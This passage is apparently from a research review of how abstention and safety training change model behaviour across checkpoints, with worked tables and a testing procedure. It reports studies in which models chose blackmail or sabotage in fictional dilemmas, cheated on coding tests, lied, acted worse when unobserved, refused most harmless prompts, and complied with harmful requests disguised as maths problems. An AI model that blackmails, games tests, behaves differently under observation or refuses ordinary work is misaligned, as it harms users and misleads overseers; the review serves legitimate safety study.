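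The models were right on 81% to 84% of the few questions they still answered, compared with 35% to 61% when told always to answer. One line of the prompt made the models abstain far more often, and they still picked questions they were likely to get right. They did this without further training, so they already had some signal of whether their answers would be correct.

### Answering ability and distinguishing ability

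If that signal exists before training, abstention training may mostly teach a model to act on it. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* tests this by comparing models trained with the ternary reward against untrained models that answer everything. A separate confidence estimator withholds the untrained models' least certain answers until their coverage matches that of the trained models.

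At coverage c, the error rate among the answers given is

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

Here r₀ is the untrained model's error rate when it answers everything. Answering ability, G_ans, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions the model still answers. Distinguishing ability, G_dis, is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the untrained model got wrong.

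The table applies this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, where r₀ is about 40% and coverage is 72.7%.

| Method | G_ans | G_dis | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward | 6.1% | 86.2% | 16.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 86.8% | 22.1% |
| P(True) | 0 | 75.4% | 26% |
| Average token probability | 0 | 43.8% | 38% |
| Random silence | 0 | 40% | 40% |

The average token probability was barely better than random silence. P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true, did much better. Semantic entropy matched the trained model. It samples ten more answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

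H = −Σ p ln p

where p is each group's share of the samples. If nine of ten answers give the same birthday, H is about 0.33. If all ten differ, it is 2.3, and the estimator treats the answer as unreliable.

Across three models and three question sets, distinguishing ability averaged 84.3% for abstention training and 84.6% for semantic entropy computed from the untrained models' samples. Those samples therefore contained about as much information on when to abstain as the trained models used. The trained models had lower error rates because they answered better, with an average G_ans of 5.1%. Training also reduced the computation needed to decide whether to abstain, since a trained model decides in a single response.

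A high G_dis can be misleading when the questions are hard. On PopQA, the untrained Qwen model got about 80% of the questions wrong, so abstaining at random would score about 80%. The ternary reward's score of 91.8% is only about 12 points above that baseline.

#### What accuracy training does to the signal

The same study also trained models with a binary reward and no option to abstain. Accuracy rose in all nine cases, but confidence scores sometimes became worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The study measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Most changes in AUROC were modest for the two Qwen models, but for Llama it often fell sharply when confidence was estimated with semantic entropy or the other methods that need no labelled answers.

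Training weakened the confidence that Llama expressed through its probabilities and repeated answers, but it had less effect on the results from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict whether an answer is correct. The researchers fitted a new probe after training, so it could adapt to the changed model, and found that much of the information was still available inside Llama. Similarly, Bottman and Oblomkov found in a logic task that a probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still identify the correct answer from the model's internal state after the model had learned to claim conclusions it hadn't proved.

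Accuracy training usually improved answers enough to outweigh the weaker signal. When models answered the same share of questions, it reduced the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average. TAPS relies on this gain and leaves abstention to a separate estimator.

Adding an estimator after abstention training is harder. In a test with Qwen3-8B, the estimator could only withhold more answers, because there was no answer to restore where the trained model had abstained. On TriviaQA, this approach did about as well as TAPS. On the other two question sets, it was sometimes better at low coverage and worse near the trained model's own coverage.

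### Training a separate selector

A better signal should let a model answer more questions without making more errors. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They kept Qwen3-14B's answers fixed and trained a selector, an adapted copy of the same model, on 8,000 of its answers, each labeled correct or incorrect. They compared the selector with a filter based on the original model's P(True) score, adjusted so that a score of 70% should mean about a 70% chance of being right.

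On TriviaQA, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Correct answers rose from about 16% to 26% of all questions, while wrong answers stayed at about 4.5%. This gain depended partly on the selector ranking answers better, so moving the old filter's threshold could not have produced it.

They also trained four versions of the answering model directly with reinforcement learning, scoring an abstention 0, below a correct answer and above a wrong one. Changing the group size or how the reward used the threshold produced no consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector, so these results don't show that selection is harder to learn through reinforcement.

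The selector's advantage was also limited to familiar questions. On NaturalQuestions, it scored worse than always abstaining, although it still beat the filter. Moon had a similar problem with a P(True) filter adjusted on TriviaQA. On PopQA, with a threshold of 75%, that filter answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than always abstaining. A separate selector therefore needs labelled answers from questions like the ones it will be used on.

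### Knowing the answer or recognizing a hard question

Selective abstention doesn't have to depend on what a particular model knows. Most models do poorly on questions about obscure people and rare events, so a model could learn to abstain when a question looks obscure. This would work better than abstaining at random, even if the model used no signal about its own memory. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) therefore controls for question difficulty when estimating how strongly confidence predicts abstention.

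Moon tested whether abstention tracks what a model knows by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on written examples of when to answer and when to abstain, based on estimates of its own chance of being right. The model chose better than a method based on surface features of the questions, but no better than a version trained on another model's estimates, so Moon concludes that the model had learned which questions are generally difficult. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on the model's own estimates worked slightly better than training on another model's, though that result comes from one run.

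The learned abstention also depended heavily on the prompt. At a stated threshold of 75%, the fine-tuned OLMo model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered 93% to 94%.

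## How to tell whether an early checkpoint is safe or only cautious

A tester who tried only the first of Moon's two prompts would have recorded almost no wrong answers from the fine-tuned OLMo model and might have called it safe. Testers could make the same mistake with any checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

A checkpoint may cause little harm in tests for several reasons. It may decline nearly every request, or it may lack the ability to do the harm being tested. It may have learned to behave well in situations that closely resemble the test. Or it may have acquired a tendency to avoid harm that also holds in situations unlike its training.

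| Reason for the low harm rate | Measurement that separates it from the others | What later training would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Declines nearly everything | Coverage, and refusal of matched harmless requests | Harm returns once training makes the model answer again |
| Lacks the ability | Forced-answer test, or harmless tasks that need the same skill | Harm rises as ability grows |
| Has fitted the test narrowly | Tests in unfamiliar situations | The test score holds while harm appears elsewhere |
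| Has a broader disposition | Little harm in unfamiliar situations, with high coverage and proven ability | Harm stays low as the model becomes more capable |

These reasons can combine. A small model may decline most requests and also be unable to carry out the rest.

Most of the evidence on how fast models learn to decline comes from question answering, where the harm is a wrong answer. Models trained for safety with reinforcement learning may well go through a similar stage of blanket caution, but this is an inference from the question-answering experiments.

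### A run that looks safe

Suppose a developer trains a medical assistant on questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer could injure a patient. The reward is the ternary one of +1, 0 and −1. The developer tests each checkpoint on the same 100 questions, and the invented results are:

| Step | Correct / abstained / wrong | Average reward | Selective accuracy | Accuracy when forced to answer |
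|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 / 5 / 65 | −0.35 | 32% | 31% |
| 10 | 24 / 31 / 45 | −0.21 | 35% | 31% |
| 20 | 14 / 66 / 20 | −0.06 | 41% | 32% |
| 40 | 4 / 93 / 3 | +0.01 | 57% | 31% |
| 80 | 2 / 98 / 0 | +0.02 | 100% | 31% |

By the last checkpoint, the assistant answers only two questions in a hundred and has stopped giving 28 correct answers that it gave at the start. Someone who tracked only reward, wrong answers and selective accuracy would conclude that training had worked, because the reward rises at every checkpoint, wrong answers fall from 65 to none, and selective accuracy ends at 100%.

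The forced-answer column shows that the assistant neither learned nor forgot much about doses. If forced-answer accuracy had dropped to 3%, the abstentions would have hidden a loss of ability. A binary reward removed abstention in the *TruthRL* runs. If later training with a binary reward did the same here without improving the assistant's knowledge, about 69 of the 100 answers would be wrong.

Suppose a second run ends with 26 correct answers, 66 abstentions and 8 errors. A developer who chose by error rate would still pick the silent assistant. If each correct answer adds one point and each error subtracts λ points, the second assistant scores 26 − 8λ and the silent one scores 2, so the silent one is better only when λ is above 3. λ might be that high for drug doses, but a notice telling patients to ask a pharmacist would be just as useful there as the silent assistant.

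### Refusing harmful requests and harmless ones

Few studies seem to measure refusal of both harmful and harmless requests at successive checkpoints of reinforcement training. The most detailed numbers come from supervised fine-tuning. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) tested five models on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless Arabic prompts. When the training examples contained only refusals, three models were refusing more than 80% of the harmless prompts by step 10, and the other two passed that level by step 30. Refusal of harmful prompts levelled off within a few steps, so the training would have looked like a quick success in a test with only harmful prompts.

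Adding helpful examples to the training data changed the outcome. Before training, the model ALLaM refused 19.4% of harmless prompts and 86.2% of harmful ones. When trained on 70% helpful examples and 30% refusals, it refused 39.9% of harmless prompts at checkpoint 50 but only 19.5% at checkpoint 200, and it refused more than 92% of harmful prompts throughout. By checkpoint 200, it was refusing harmless prompts about as often as before training while still refusing more of the harmful ones. However, Zbib and colleagues also report a 28.1% refusal rate on harmless prompts for ALLaM with this mixture, so it is uncertain how far the rate fell.

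The next table gives the sensitivity measure d′ for two of the models after supervised training on a mixture and again after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

| Model and training | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 8.3% | 69.9% | 1.9 |
| After supervised training | 18.6% | 92.4% | 2.3 |
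| After DPO | 13.7% | 89.5% | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 10.6% | 79.6% | 2.1 |
| After supervised training | 22.0% | 92.8% | 2.2 |
| After DPO | 31.3% | 96.2% | 2.3 |

Supervised training made Qwen better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, but mostly made Llama refuse more. DPO then made Qwen less cautious and Llama more cautious, with almost no effect on d′ for either model. Llama after DPO would rank as the safest model in the table if judged by harmful prompts alone.

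Harmless prompts that look harmful are a harder test. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models resisted over 90% of toxic prompts, but all three refused more than 20% of harmless lookalikes such as "How to kill a python process". Refusal rates for toxic prompts and harmless lookalikes rose together as training continued.

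Lu and colleagues also tracked the smallest model's probability of refusing a plain request to describe how a hurricane forms. It reached about 10% in the early and middle part of training, even though the model's responses were still good. This is one prompt in one run, but it suggests that counting only written refusals can miss a growing tendency to refuse. They attribute the spread of refusals to how similarly toxic prompts and lookalikes affect the model's parameters. This similarity stayed high throughout supervised training, so more of the same training probably wouldn't separate the two. ALLaM recovered on general harmless prompts, which doesn't show that it would also recover on lookalikes.

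A low refusal rate is no better as a measure of harm. The harm rate on harmful requests is

harm rate = share not refused × share of those responses that are harmful

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tests models both on their own and inside software for scientific work. On its own, GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of harmful requests and gave harmful answers to 2.7%. Inside DrugAgent, it refused only 8.7% but gave harmful answers to just 1.3%. If no refusals were counted as harmful, about 5% of the responses that weren't refusals were harmful when the model ran on its own, compared with about 1.4% inside DrugAgent. These rates don't show whether the remaining responses gave safe advice or were just useless. For the Arabic models, people read 44 responses to harmful prompts that the models had failed to refuse effectively. They judged 25 harmful, 9 partly harmful or mixed,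 6 confused and 4 helpful in a safe way.

### Low harm from limited ability

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The evaluation organization METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

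A judgement like this can be correct for one model but may not apply to the next. If a model causes no catastrophe because it is unable to, that record stops being evidence of safety when its abilities improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale. An earlier Anthropic report, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines, extended its low-risk assessment to future models within a specified scope. An assessment based on inability needs a similar limit.

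For factual questions, a forced-answer test shows whether a model that abstains knows the answer, as it did for Che and colleagues' collapsed model. Dangerous skills are harder to test this way because the tester first has to get past the model's refusal. A developer can instead test the same skill on a harmless task, or train a copy of the model to comply and keep that copy contained.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b on a standard set of harmful requests. The model gave no seriously harmful answers to the original requests, but it gave harmful answers to 8% of them when the researchers rewrote them as mathematics problems. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with requests rewritten in this way. Within 60 steps, the harm rate on new rewritten requests reached 82%. Since reinforcement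 learning is slow to teach new facts, most of the ability was probably there from the start, hidden by the original refusals.

### Tests unlike the training

After that training, the model still gave almost no harmful answers when the same requests were worded plainly, because the reward had penalized answering them in that form. It would therefore have passed a standard safety test, even though it answered four in five harmful requests in another form. Khursheed and colleagues created this gap deliberately, but ordinary safety training can also produce one.

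*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took the harmful option 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI refusing the harmful option in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. Transcripts that also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

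Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, even though the problem looked solved on the original dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

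Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma as from about 85 million tokens of the dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better in the audits. The two models scored nearly the same on the dilemmas, so only the audits showed which model had changed more broadly and which had fit the dilemmas narrowly. These comparisons used supervised training, though Kutasov and colleagues say reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects.

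Identical safety training can produce different dispositions. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different sets of values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values, a difference that a test resembling the shared fine-tuning data could easily miss.

A small change, such as a different name or writing system, can make a situation unfamiliar to a model. Kutasov and colleagues found more misbehaviour in one of the dilemmas when they changed the AI's name from Claude to something else. Zbib and colleagues found that, after the supervised training in the table above, Qwen2.5-7B refused 92.4% of harmful prompts in the main test but 43.3% of a separate set in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. The software around a model can also change how often it refuses. Under an automated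 attack that kept revising its prompts, GPT-5.5 refused 80% of harmful scientific requests on its own and 6% inside a system called ChemToolAgent, while successful attacks rose from 2% to 60%. Another system had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2, so the direction of the effect isn't predictable.

A refusal may also not last. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tracks AI agents after they first refuse a dangerous request and measures how many later take an unsafe action anyway. The share was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. A test that stopped at the first response would have scored all of those refusals as safe.

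### After further training

After safety training, developers usually teach a model new facts or skills, and this can unintentionally remove caution.

*SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examines how fine-tuning affects whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct admits that it doesn't know something. Before this fine-tuning, the model said it had no information about whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025, which was after its training data ended. The answer is Pope Francis. After ordinary fine-tuning on a set of unrelated invented facts, the model answered that a 14-year-old boy had died. A version trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, named Ringo Starr.

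The model was fine-tuned on three sets of new facts, and people judged how often it acknowledged not knowing answers it could not have known. Two of the sets, PISTOL and TOFU, contain invented facts, and the third covers news from 2025.

| Training method | After PISTOL | After TOFU | After news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Mixing in other examples | 81% | 49% | 65% |
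| SEAT | 95% | 98% | 98% |

All four methods taught the new facts almost perfectly. A developer who tested only the new facts would have seen no difference between a model that still abstained and one that never did.

SEAT limits the damage by freezing most of the parameters, 80% in the version that worked best, and by adding a penalty to the training objective. For each training question, it substitutes an invented person or thing for the real subject, and penalizes the model for departing from its original predictions on the altered question:

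loss = loss on the new facts + γ · KL(original model ‖ trained model)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. On PISTOL, freezing alone preserved 81% abstention, the penalty alone 63%, and both together 95%. The trained models also answered 99.1% of questions about familiar facts correctly on average, which rules out blanket abstention.

Shen and colleagues prove that the change in the average tendency to abstain is at most a constant times the average distance the model's final internal states have moved on the unknown questions. A developer could use this distance as a warning between full tests. If it is tiny, abstention can't have changed much, but if it is large, abstention still may not have changed.

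Before fine-tuning, the model's internal states clearly separated familiar facts from invented ones, so the zeros don't show that the original abstention was superficial. Ordinary fine-tuning removed both the separation and the abstention. Useful, selective behaviour can be fragile, so repeating a test after more training measures whether caution will last, not whether it was selective in the first place.

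Khursheed and colleagues provide the best comparison at two points in reinforcement learning. They first used documents, examples and 60 steps of GRPO to teach copies of gpt-oss-20b a written constitution, with rules against causing serious harm and gaming tests. Then they trained these models and the original to answer harmful requests written as mathematics.

| Model | Harm rate at step 60 | Harm rate at step 120 |
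|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 82% | About the same as the models below |
| Trained on the constitution | 60% | About the same as the original |
| Trained on the constitution, which part of the reward still supported | Lower than 60% | 65% |

At step 60, the constitution seemed to offer real protection. By step 120, most of that protection had gone, unless part of the reward still supported the constitution. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned to comply about as slowly as one with the rule, so the rule didn't cause the delay. This training rewarded the harmful behaviour directly, so it is a much harsher test than more training on mathematics or coding would be.

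Some effects did last. After the same models trained in coding environments that rewarded cheating, they cheated on coding tests but still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks. Other effects faded even without opposing rewards. Training on documents and examples had reduced lying on a set of factual questions, but the lying rate rose back close to its original level during the GRPO stage, even though that stage rewarded following the constitution, including its rule of honesty.

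In a more encouraging case, Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a small Claude model, some of them on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and then put all of them through reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness. Alignment improved in every version, and those trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. Because both stages of training aimed at alignment, the result doesn't show whether the advantage would survive training for capability alone. On that question, Khursheed and colleagues cite one study in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly and another in which some effects of earlier alignment training disappeared.

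### Testing a series of checkpoints

A developer can combine these measurements into one procedure. The early checkpoints need to be close together, perhaps every five steps for the first 50, because Che and colleagues' models collapsed within ten steps and refusal-only training went wrong almost as fast.

1. At every checkpoint, record coverage next to the rate of errors or harm, with the same questions and prompts each time. If errors fall only as fast as coverage does, the model is answering less without choosing better.
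2. Run a forced-answer test on the same questions. For harmful skills, use harmless tasks that need the same skill, or a contained copy trained to comply. Low harm is evidence of good behaviour only once the ability is there.
3. Pair every harmful request with a harmless one that resembles it, and calculate d′ from the two refusal rates. Include ordinary requests too, since blanket caution can reach those.
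4. Change the wording, language, software and length of the interaction. Keep these tests out of both training and the choice of checkpoint, because a test that guides either one gradually stops being unfamiliar.
5. Copy the checkpoints that look promising, give each copy the capability training planned for the final model, and repeat the other four steps. Do the same with a copy that had no safety training. The gap between the two shows what the safety training still contributes.

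The number of tests limits what these results can establish. A model that does harm 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests without a failure, so passing all 100 rules out a rate that high with only about 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 tests without a failure. A model that detects a test may also behave better in it than it would in use, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal this.

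### When early caution is worth keeping

Finished models that do little harm don't usually refuse everything. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions for a care robot and matched harmless ones. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and those that obeyed fewer harmful instructions did not refuse noticeably more of the harmless ones. This shows that a model can be both low in harm and useful, but developers had time to correct these models before release, so the result is weak evidence about a model at step 20 of a training run.

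*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models complied with more harmless requests when safety interventions began earlier in pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the excessive refusals of early chat models came from the developers' choice of data and the balance they wanted, not from the training method, and recommends changing the data.

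Speed is also weak evidence that a behaviour is superficial. A model that can already distinguish which questions it can answer, or which requests are harmful, can begin to act on that distinction within a few steps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, 3 million tokens of advice produced a broader improvement than 85 million tokens of dilemmas, so the amount of training is a poor guide to how widely a behaviour generalises. A change in only the first few tokens of a response doesn't prove that the behaviour is superficial either, because the computation that selects those tokens may draw on much of the network.

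How much caution to keep depends on how many harmless prompts the model refuses as a result. When Zbib and colleagues raised their target for refusing harmful prompts from 90% to 95%, the best available versions of the models refused another 8 to 23 of every 100 harmless prompts, and one model had no version that reached the target. A service that screens messages for threats might accept that, but a medical or legal assistant would turn away many people with ordinary questions.
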